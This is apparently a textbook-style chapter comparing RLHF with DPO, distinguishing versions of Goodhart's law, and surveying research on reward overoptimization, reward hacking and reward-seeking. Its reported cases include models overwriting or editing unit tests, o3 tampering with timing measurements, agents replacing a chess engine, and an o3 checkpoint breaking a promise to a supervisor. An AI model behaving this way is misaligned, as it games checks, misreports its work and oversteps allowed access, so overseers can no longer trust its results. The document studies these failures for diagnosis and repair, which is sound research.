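The networks may also be too limited. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that with unlimited data and perfect optimization, the two methods perform equally well if the reward model can express the true reward and the policy can express the optimal policy. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better, because it learns the correct reward and then finds the best policy the network can express. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage because it learns from the preferences without using that model. Developers can't assume the two networks are equally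 capable. Shi and colleagues note that InstructGPT combined a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using another model's harmlessness score in place of the true reward. They used an online version of DPO, which draws fresh responses from the policy during training. When they weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF did better. When they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, DPO did better. With both weakened, RLHF did worse, which they attribute to how weak that reward model was. The experiments are small by current standards, but they are controlled, and changing which network is weak reverses the result.

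The two methods also differ when data is limited. A reward model only has to score a finished response, while DPO's implicit reward comes from a policy that chooses one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the policy must also learn how promising each unfinished response is. Shi and colleagues construct a task where only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, the error in the learned reward shrinks roughly like k log d/n for a reward model and no faster than d/n for DPO. The better rate requires an estimator that searches for the few relevant features. Another estimator needs less computation, but its guarantee is too loose to prove an advantage at the sample sizes where the limit on DPO applies. In their experiments, though, which used between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons, the separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

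DPO did better in earlier experiments. Rafailov and colleagues compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, on summaries of Reddit posts. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. In a test on film reviews, DPO got a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence even when PPO had access to the true reward. A faulty reward model can't explain that result, so PPO must not have reached the optimum the two methods share. Shi and colleagues cite later, larger studies in which RLHF beat DPO when its reward signal was good. A student who learned only that the two are equivalent would expect a tie in all these experiments.

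Only some of the remedies available with RLHF carry over to DPO. If a model trained with RLHF starts to write strange text, developers can look up the reward model's scores for that text, collect new comparisons on it and retrain. With DPO, new comparisons still help. Developers can also compute β log(π/π_ref) for the text, but this isn't an independent check, because the number is high whenever the policy has become more likely to write that text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says DPO's main limitation is that its comparisons usually come from some other model and resemble the policy's own writing less and less as training goes on. The guide recommends online DPO, in which the current policy writes several responses, a reward model scores them, and the best and worst become a new training pair. That restores the missing row of the table but requires a reward model again.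 Shi and colleagues also prove that online DPO can't always close the gap with RLHF when the policy network is too weak.

Whether DPO fits the principle depends on how the principle is worded. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some people count DPO as a form of RLHF, but they reserve the name for the two-stage procedure. On that definition, DPO is only a close analogy because it lacks a separate reward model. On the wording used here, the instructor's entry could read: "DPO is an instance under stated conditions. It has the same optimum as RLHF if the Bradley-Terry model holds, the networks are expressive enough, and there are enough comparisons to cover the responses the policy might give. In its standard form, the policy generates no responses during training."

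## What Goodhart's law says and which reward hacks it explains

Whether DPO counts as RLHF depends on the definition of RLHF. The same problem is worse for Goodhart's law, because several different claims go by that name and they cover different reward hacks.

### From monetary targets to a slogan

In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each tended to pick the measure of money whose relationship with national income had been most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. He meant this as a humorous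 throwaway line and based it on limited observations.

The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", appeared in a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Both versions are about the link between a measure and something else, and neither implies that the goal itself gets worse. A central bank could find that the money supply no longer predicts inflation and still have lower inflation than before.

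Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms that can break the link:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest scores also chooses the luckiest. The student with the best mark out of 500 is probably good and probably also had a good day.
- Extremal: optimization reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. A straight line may describe how crops respond to the doses of fertilizer a farmer has tried, and fail badly at ten times the dose.
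- Causal: someone acts on the proxy by a route that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who raises pupils' marks by hand hasn't taught them anything.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals responds to the measure. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, British officials paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

These mechanisms often occur together, and the last two both apply to a coding agent that edits its own tests. Only some of the mechanisms make things worse, and the regressional one doesn't do so by itself.

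### Selecting on a noisy score

Let V be the true value of an answer, E the error in its score, and U = V + E the score. Suppose V and E are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An answer that scores 4 then has an expected true value of 2, because V and E have the same distribution and so, on average, each contributes half of the score.

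The score therefore overstates the true value by 2 points. But an answer that scores 4 is still better on average than one that scores 2, whose expected true value is 1. The same happens in best-of-n sampling, where a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With 10 answers, the winner's average score is about 2.2 and its average true value is 1.1. With 1,000 answers, these averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3, so the true value and the gap between it and the score both roughly double.

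*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general formula for normal variables. When both means are zero, the expected true value is the score U multiplied by Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(E)), where Var is variance. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, this fraction is a quarter, so an answer that scores 4 has an expected true value of 1. The fraction can get very small but never negative. Gao and colleagues conclude that if this were the only kind of Goodhart effect, true reward would always rise with the proxy.

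### When large errors are common enough

A different kind of error changes the result. Suppose a bug adds 100 points to one answer in a thousand, regardless of quality, and every other answer's score equals its true value. Keeping only answers that score above 2 gives an average true value of 2.27. Raising the threshold to 3 lowers the average to 1.89, and raising it to 4 lowers it to 0.13, little better than choosing at random. Answers with a true value above 4 are so rare that almost every answer scoring above 4 got there because of the bug.

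*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, so extreme values are not very rare. The proof assumes that error and true value are independent, that the error meets a slightly stronger version of this condition, and that the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. As the minimum score for selecting an answer rises, the expected true value of the selected answers falls back to the average of all answers. If the error's tail is light enough instead, and there is no limit to how good an answer can be, the expected true value grows without limit.

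The KL penalty in RLHF doesn't rule out a policy that scores higher with little gain in true value. Suppose that under the reference policy the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, for t ≥ 1. A new policy that scores above 100 one time in a hundred, instead of one time in a million, raises the average score by about 1.5. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.08. If the policy instead scores above 1,000 one time in a thousand, up from one in a billion, the gain is again about 1.5 but the divergence is only 0.013. A policy can therefore get the same improvement in score with almost no KL divergence, and if true value is light-tailed, a policy that close to the reference can't have much higher true value. Kwa and colleagues don't claim that training must find such a policy, because other policies also score well.

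They also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. Using the best string 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out others that would be worth exploiting.

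In the bug example, strong selection ends up useless but not harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the useless outcome the weak Goodhart's law and the harmful one the strong Goodhart's law. Error can do harm when it depends on true value, for instance if the answers a reward model overrates most are bad ones. Kwa and colleagues suspect this explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though reward models seem to be light-tailed. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, light-tailed errors affect only mediocre answers, so strong selection finds mediocre answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, are more reassuring about light tails and conclude that dependence between error and true value doesn't change the nature of the effect,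 presumably because they define it differently.

Some proxy errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every answer too high by the same amount, which still ranks all answers correctly. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), the proxy's accuracy among the best answers is what matters. A student who knows only the slogan can't predict whether optimization will make true value rise, level off or collapse.

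### A narrower law: first better, then worse

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) predict that optimizing the proxy first improves performance on the true objective and then, past some critical point, reduces it. Because this prediction describes how performance changes as optimization increases, an experiment can refute it in a given case.

Their explanation is geometric. Imagine a walker who wants to go north but follows a compass that points 60 degrees too far east. In open country, every 100 metres of walking still takes the walker 50 metres further north. Then the walker reaches a long wall running from west-northwest to east-southeast. The only way to get further in the compass's direction is to turn right and follow the wall. Each 100 metres along the wall takes the walker about 61 metres further in that direction, but also about 38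 metres back south.

The walker's position stands for how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. North is the direction of true reward, and the compass shows the direction of the proxy. Both directions are fixed because each reward is a linear function of these frequencies. The walls are limits on the possible frequencies, which can't be negative, for example. Hitting a wall doesn't always make true reward fall, since a wall running due north would send the walker the right way. A fall in true reward becomes more likely as the two directions get further apart.

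Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds, including grids, random networks of up to 512 states, and trees. They made better and worse proxies by mixing the true reward with a second random reward in varying proportions. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, true reward rose and then fell. That percentage depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it is weak evidence of how often language models behave this way. It does show that an imperfect proxy often causes no fall in true reward.

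The theory also suggests stopping training before the fall can start, which requires an upper limit on the angle between proxy and true reward. Early stopping prevented the fall in every experiment, but the average loss of reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment.

Karwowski and colleagues describe this rise and fall as "an instance of reward gaming", by which they mean any unintended way for an agent to increase its reward. An agent that behaves badly from the start of training may be gaming its reward, but its behaviour isn't an instance of Goodhart's law in their sense.

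Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, leave out the curve altogether. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected total reward. In other words, switching from π to π′ looks like progress and makes things worse. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each equally. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But if it can also act at random, always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time is worth 1.5 to the owner and 0.5 to the proxy. Cleaning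 only the attic is worth 1 to both, and the reversal is back.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, among all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. Nearly every practical proxy is therefore hackable, and hackability is, as they write, "far from a guarantee of hacking", so the definition is a poor guide to which proxies will cause trouble. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more selective test, under which an optimized policy counts as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation.

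### Measuring the curve in RLHF

The best-known evidence for a rise and fall in language models is the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Then they optimized a GPT-3 model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

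Two formulas fitted the results, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. A larger β makes the gain start falling sooner. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to zero when d reaches 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

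Larger proxy reward models withstood more optimization, and those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The gold score of a policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as that of one with 1.2 billion, though the larger policy had less to gain. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues thought this might depend on their settings. They attributed the fall in gold score mainly to the extremal mechanism, since optimization pushes answers away from those the proxy was trained on. Because the experiment involved no people, it couldn't show any difference between the gold model's labels and what people want.

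### What later studies confirmed and changed

Later studies found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the rise and fall. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

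Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give a formula in which the largest achievable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL developers allow. They recommend letting K grow with log M. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which would justify only about twice the KL and raise the achievable gain by about 40%.

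They checked the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, while M itself explained only 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the test barely distinguishes the two logarithmic forms. Their experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model and again used a gold model instead of people.

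Developers can also collect fresh comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds would add βd log k to the final gold score, so each extra round would help less. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that Wolf and colleagues later found that retraining did slow overoptimization, with diminishing gains.

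*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarizes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can rise and then fall, but can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. A legal reasoning model in *Better Call Reward* (2026) may be a case of falling from the start. Its proxy reward rose from −0.350 at training step 15 to −0.088 at step 45, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. Accuracy could have improved before step 15, but these measurements don't show that.

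### Where the CoastRunners boat fits

The boat that circles for points instead of racing is probably the most common classroom example of Goodhart's law. Its fit depends on the wording:

| Wording | Condition | The boat |
|---|---|---|
| Goodhart, 1975 | An observed regularity breaks down when someone uses it for control | Unknown: points may have tracked racing among ordinary players |
| Popular version | The measure stops being good once it is a target | Met: a high score no longer indicates good racing |
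| Karwowski and colleagues | True performance rises, then falls | Unknown |
| Skalse and colleagues | Proxy and true reward rank two policies in opposite orders | Met if some policy finishes the race with fewer points |

The usual accounts describe only the boat's final behaviour. The case is an instance of the narrow law if the boat learned to race early in training and later switched to circling, but not if it went straight from random steering to circling, because then its racing never improved. A plot of how much of the course the boat completed at each stage of training would show which happened.

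Early stopping would help only if the boat raced well at some point in training. Changing the reward could help whether or not it did. Collecting more human comparisons would not help, because the proxy was the game's own score.

The boat doesn't fit clearly under any one of the four mechanisms either. The score wasn't noisy, so the regressional mechanism doesn't apply. Circling may be extremal, a case that ordinary play never reached, or causal, a way of raising the score without racing. An instructor could write: "The boat shows that a proxy and a goal can diverge. It is an instance of the popular version of Goodhart's law. We don't know whether its racing improved at first, so it isn't evidence that performance on the goal rises and then falls."

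### The case for a broad label

There are good reasons to keep using "Goodhart" for all of this. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts reward hacking, overoptimization and Goodhart's law under one heading. It advises developers not to trust a high reward-model score and to check the system with human judgments and adversarial prompts kept out of training. This advice applies whatever the mechanism, and a developer who sees a suspiciously good score needs it before anyone knows the cause. The narrow definition would also exclude the legal model if its accuracy fell from the start, although its users would be no better off. Researchers use the word broadly too, so students have to recognize that usage.

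The label "Goodhart effect" is too broad to determine which fix to use. New comparisons help with extremal errors but, according to Gao and colleagues' analysis, don't change the regressional shortfall. Capping the reward removes a heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent that would then have no incentive to pursue huge gains. Courses can keep the label and ask students to add a sentence giving the mechanism and the evidence for it, such as "Long-windedness is a Goodhart effect, probably extremal, because longer answers were better in the training comparisons but stopped being better as the policy made them even longer."

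## Reward hacks with other causes

Naming a Goodhart mechanism doesn't show how a model came to cheat. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum post from March 2026, points out that people use "reward hacking" for two phenomena. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that the reward function scores highly but the developers did not want. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task given in its instructions, whatever caused it to do so.

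### Misspecified rewards and task gaming

Misspecified-reward exploitation is a relation between a trained model, the reward function its developers used, and the reward function they would have wanted, if anyone can define it. The model has to score well on the first function and badly on the second. Suppose two assistants flatter their users in exactly the same way. Developers trained one against a reward model that overrates flattery, while the other learned to flatter by imitating text, and no reward function scored it. Only the first is a case of misspecified-reward exploitation, but nobody could tell which assistant that was by reading their answers.

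Task gaming is visible without any such history. If a user asks for a sorting function and gets code that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs, the user can see the cheating by reading the task, the tests and the code. Here the model has information about the measure, and its code fails the user's intention. In misspecified-reward exploitation, the measure is the training reward, which the model may have no information about, and the intention is the developer's.

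The boat in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) exploited its reward, but it wasn't gaming a task, because nobody had given it one in words. The forum post adds a milder example, a preference model that favours the word "genuinely" more than its developers intended. In coding, exploiting a reward and gaming a task often coincide. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes two training environments for a small open model, Qwen3-4B. In one, the model can overwrite the tests for its code, and learning to do that would both exploit the reward and game the task. In the other, a medical conversation, part of the reward is for flattery, so a model that learns to flatter exploits a bad reward without gaming a stated task.

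### Cheating without a faulty reward

Task gaming can also occur alone. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, tried to produce a cheating model by training only on honest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems along with the test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write an exception for the wrong one. With a system prompt urging it to do so if necessary, it cheated 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and removed any remaining cheats using a language model and a manual check, which left 146 examples.

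They then trained the model on these examples in two ways. Training with the system prompt left in place reduced cheating, but training with it removed raised cheating on new problems of the same kind well above the original model's rate.

The probable cause is the reasoning before the answers. The reasoning mentions the test cases in half of the examples, states an intention to pass them in 32%, and identifies a test as wrong in 20%. In one example, the task is to return the smallest of three numbers, but the expected output in one test is 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considers adding a condition to get around such tests, then writes correct code. The label "honest" is right, but training on the example also makes the model more likely to consider cheating.

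This result comes from fine-tuning in one coding setting, and Azarbal and colleagues think it almost certainly doesn't explain why frontier models cheat today. They also didn't train on the answers with the reasoning removed, which would test their explanation directly. The same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every model, though, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. The experiment shows that cheating can arise without a wrong label, but it doesn't show that labels are unimportant.

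Text that merely discusses reward hacking can also change how often a model does it. In preliminary experiments reported in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues further trained several pretrained Anthropic models on one of two sets of synthetic documents. The first set described Anthropic's model Claude as often hacking its rewards, and the second described it as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. In Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first and fell to 2.9% after the second. One other model showed no increase after the first set, and the researchers don't know why.

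Those rates come from tasks that invite exaggeration, and some of the criteria for a hack were vague, such as pretentious language. A clearer test used Python problems where the model could see the grading code and overwrite the test function. Before this test, the Haiku models had reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of their answers. The model trained on documents about a cheating Claude tried to overwrite the tests in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model without documents. It succeeded in 0.03% of cases, and no other model succeeded. These rates are very small, but the models had never been rewarded for this behaviour. Hu and colleagues also found that more realistic post-training reduced overwriting to zero or nearly zero. They used about 150 million tokens of documents about the cheating Claude, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect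 of the few such documents in ordinary training data.

Demonstrations of cheating are a third source of reward hacks. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports that models trained without a reward function to imitate low-stakes cheats went on to hack a chess game to win. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating in as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples was enough for models to learn it.

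### When the reward is at fault

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, November 2025) describes a case in which a faulty reward did reinforce cheating. One trick was to redefine an object's equality comparison so that checking it against the right answer always returned true. This is task gaming, since any programmer can see the cheat in the code, and also misspecified-reward exploitation, since the training reward scored it highly. The study found that models trained this way also became more broadly misaligned.

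*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found a similar pattern. Misalignment rose only in the runs where models learned to hack. But when the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, the models that hacked showed about as little misalignment as those that never hacked. Using such prompts, known as inoculation prompts, is roughly the reverse of what Azarbal and colleagues did. They removed a prompt that invited cheating, and the model learned to think about cheating without being invited to.

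When the reward causes the hack, changing the reward can fix it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviours. They first scored the auditor on how concerning its results looked, then tried a reward for targets with a planted behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target, and this method was more robust. They also had to include targets with nothing to find to keep false alarms rare.

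A reward function that allows cheating doesn't always lead a model to cheat. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to use the exploits very slowly unless told to look for hacks. So a student who finds a flaw in a reward function hasn't yet shown that the flaw caused a model to cheat.

### What METR's observations leave open

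METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, observes only their behaviour. In a pre-release assessment of OpenAI's o3, it found attempts at reward hacking in 1% to 2% of all task attempts, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. It instead copied the output of the reference solution, calling this a "cheating route" in a code comment. It eventually tampered with the time measurements so that it could record an arbitrary running time.

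Transcripts like this establish task gaming. METR's June 2025 post *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* also took the cheating as evidence that the models had learned to cheat in training, though it acknowledged in a footnote that models receive no reward for their scores on METR's tests. In the comments on *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, its author replies that this explanation is plausible but not the only one. For example, training on a sound reward could have made o3 persistent, and that persistence might have led it to cheat on a task it couldn't solve honestly.

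Both histories would produce the same transcript. OpenAI could look for evidence that METR doesn't have, by searching the training records for cheats that earned a high reward, or by repeating part of the run with the loopholes closed. If the new model cheated just as often, faulty rewards would not be the main cause.

When researchers at Palisade asked models to beat a strong chess engine, o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 sometimes replaced the engine with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position. The forum post notes that a paper on this cheating explains it with examples of bad training rewards, although the experiment involved no training. The post's author finds nothing wrong with the paper, but a student could easily think the finding is about reward functions.

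### Bugs and tampering

Even with full training records, a developer has to work out why the score didn't match the intention. Sometimes the goal is well chosen and the code has a bug. The company Sakana AI built an agent to make programs for graphics chips run faster without changing what they do. Its evaluation script ran a reference program, then the agent's version, and checked that the outputs matched. One of the agent's programs did no work and reused the memory where the reference program had left the answer. The goal of producing the same output in less time was fine, and clearing the memory between the two runs would have blocked this trick. According to the post that collects these cases, Sakana missed the problem and independent researchers found it after the release.

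Sakana's agent exploited an existing fault, whereas o3 interfered with the scoring by changing the timer. This was not quite reward tampering, because METR's score was not a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two models that Redwood Research trained on coding tasks with a reward that depended on unit tests. Both learned to edit the test files. Making the test directory read-only, as in the first section's example, would fix this.

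Milder cheating may lead to tampering. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, who trained models in a series of environments that called for increasingly sophisticated cheating. Some models then altered their reward function directly.

In the forum post's broad sense, bugs and tampering still count as exploitation of a misspecified reward if training rewards the result. The narrower names are useful because they identify what to repair.

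### Whether models seek reward

The textbook correction discussed earlier drew on Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his view, reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, repeats Turner's example of a robot in which the sight of rubbish triggers a grabbing routine, and reward for a clean room strengthens that routine.

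Turner, who mentored the experiment with honest answers, counts its result as support for his view because training on the right answers also strengthened thoughts about cheating. But a commenter points out that training makes a piece of written reasoning more likely through whatever change to the network is easiest, which may not strengthen the computation that originally produced the text. So the experiment is better evidence about written reasoning than about what happens inside the network.

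The opposing argument is that reinforcement learning should favour models that work out what their grader checks, because such models can score well in almost any environment. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. Meinke (2026) distinguishes it from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. The boat hacked its reward without seeking it, and a model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it could cheat on its tests but refrains because it expects a grader to notice.

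As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave identically. Højmark and colleagues separate them by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of it on synthetic documents about coding style. In one set of documents, the grader rewards a style f and users want the opposite, ¬f. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The measure is

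R(G_f, U_¬f) − R(G_¬f, U_f)

where R is how often a copy uses style f, and G and U show what the grader and the users prefer. With invented numbers, a model that uses f 70% of the time in the first condition and 30% in the second has a gap of 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users has a negative gap. The researchers mostly report differences in log-odds, because a percentage that starts near 0 or 100 has little room to move.

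The conflict between the parties' preferences is essential because, in early trials with documents about only one party's preferences, models assumed that the other parties wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader could therefore have been trying to please users. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party, but in three of four evaluations the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

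They then tested four checkpoints of a version of o3 without safety training, saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning run. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's preference for the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law grew as training went on. Its preferences among those three changed much less.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. It broke it 9% of the time when the documents reversed those roles. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of beliefs about the grader therefore grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

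This is good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training, but it comes from one run and mostly from short coding tasks. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo may not seek reward, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model could mean either.

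According to the March 2026 forum post, nobody had yet observed a reward-seeker, meaning a model that cares about reward for its own sake. The July study doesn't distinguish such a model from one that pleases its grader to protect some other goal. Meinke, a co-author of that study, now describes models as "pretty convergently" reward-seeking, which seems too strong given the result on Olmo.

Turner's mechanism can itself produce reward-seeking, because thinking about the grader is also a computation that reward can strengthen. Suppose a model writes 100 answers. In 20 of them it reasons about the grader, and 15 of those pass. Of the other 80, only 40 pass. In a simplified training step that keeps only the 55 passing answers, the share with grader reasoning rises from 20% to 27%, although nobody rewarded that reasoning. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes this.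 In its simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency is

Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, w is the weight that training gives an answer, w̄ is the average weight, and Cov is the covariance. Here that is 0.04/0.55, or about 7 percentage points. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports simulations with the same pattern. Traits absent from the reward function spread when they went together with reward and declined when they went against it.

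Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) presents a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The measurements are meant to test the qualitative arguments on which such debates have mostly relied. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If developers spread 1,000 training examples evenly over 20 environments, a trick that works in only one environment can help in 50 examples, while working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000. In the model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if training is varied enough. But a commenter pointed out that arithmetic is also useful in many environments and isn't reward-seeking. A strategy's breadth therefore helps predict whether it will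 spread, but finding out whether it is reward-seeking takes something like the July study's test.

"Reward is not the optimization target" is therefore a valid warning against assuming that reinforcement learning produces a reward-seeker, but it isn't true of every current model.

### What the shared gap explains

A teacher could correctly reply that in all these cases of cheating, a model does well on a measure without fulfilling the intention behind it. The forum post gives this as the reason the two phenomena share a name. Like the broad label "Goodhart", this description is a useful warning when the cause is not yet known.

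Describing a reward hack as a gap between measure and intention doesn't identify which measure failed, whose intention was involved or what to change. A student who knows only that a coding agent passed its tests dishonestly can't choose between rewriting the reward, locking the test files and cleaning the training data. The description also doesn't cover Meinke's well-behaved reward-seeker, because no gap is visible while the model believes a grader is rewarding good behaviour. The late o3 checkpoint kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

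More than one row of this table can apply to the same case.

| Mechanism | Diagnostic question | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward overrates unwanted behaviour | Did this behaviour earn a high reward in training? | Change the reward, as Rosu and Wang did |
| Implementation bug | Does the code compute what the developers meant it to? | Fix the code and score the results again |
| Reward tampering | Can the agent write to anything that computes or stores its score? | Remove that access, for instance with read-only tests and a separate timer |
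| Reasoning about cheating in honest examples | Does the reasoning discuss cheating that the training prompt doesn't mention? | Keep the original prompt in training, or filter the reasoning as well as the answers |
| Documents or demonstrations of cheating | Does the model already cheat before any reward could have reinforced it? | Clean the data, and test whether later training removes the tendency |
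| Reward-seeking | Does behaviour change when only beliefs about the grader change? | No proven remedy; measure it throughout training and don't take good test results as proof of alignment |

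## What RLHF reward models learn about preferences and values

When a faulty reward causes cheating, developers can change the reward. In RLHF this means changing the reward model, so they need to know what it has learned from people's choices. Researchers often say it has learned "human values", without much explanation. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on value alignment, found through citations of four influential papers on training from human feedback. Of these, 82% used preferences as a proxy for values, and 79% neither defined nor described values. This sample probably overrepresents preference-based methods, but students will read many of these papers.

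To test the claim, an instructor could state the principle that a reward model has learned a group's values if a higher score always means an answer better serves what the group cares about, for new prompts as well as those in the training data.

### From a value to a score

Suppose a labeller cares about both honesty and kindness. A user asks an assistant whether a short story is ready to send to a publisher, and it isn't. Answer A says so and bluntly lists the faults. Answer B praises the story and gently mentions one fault. The labeller chooses A.

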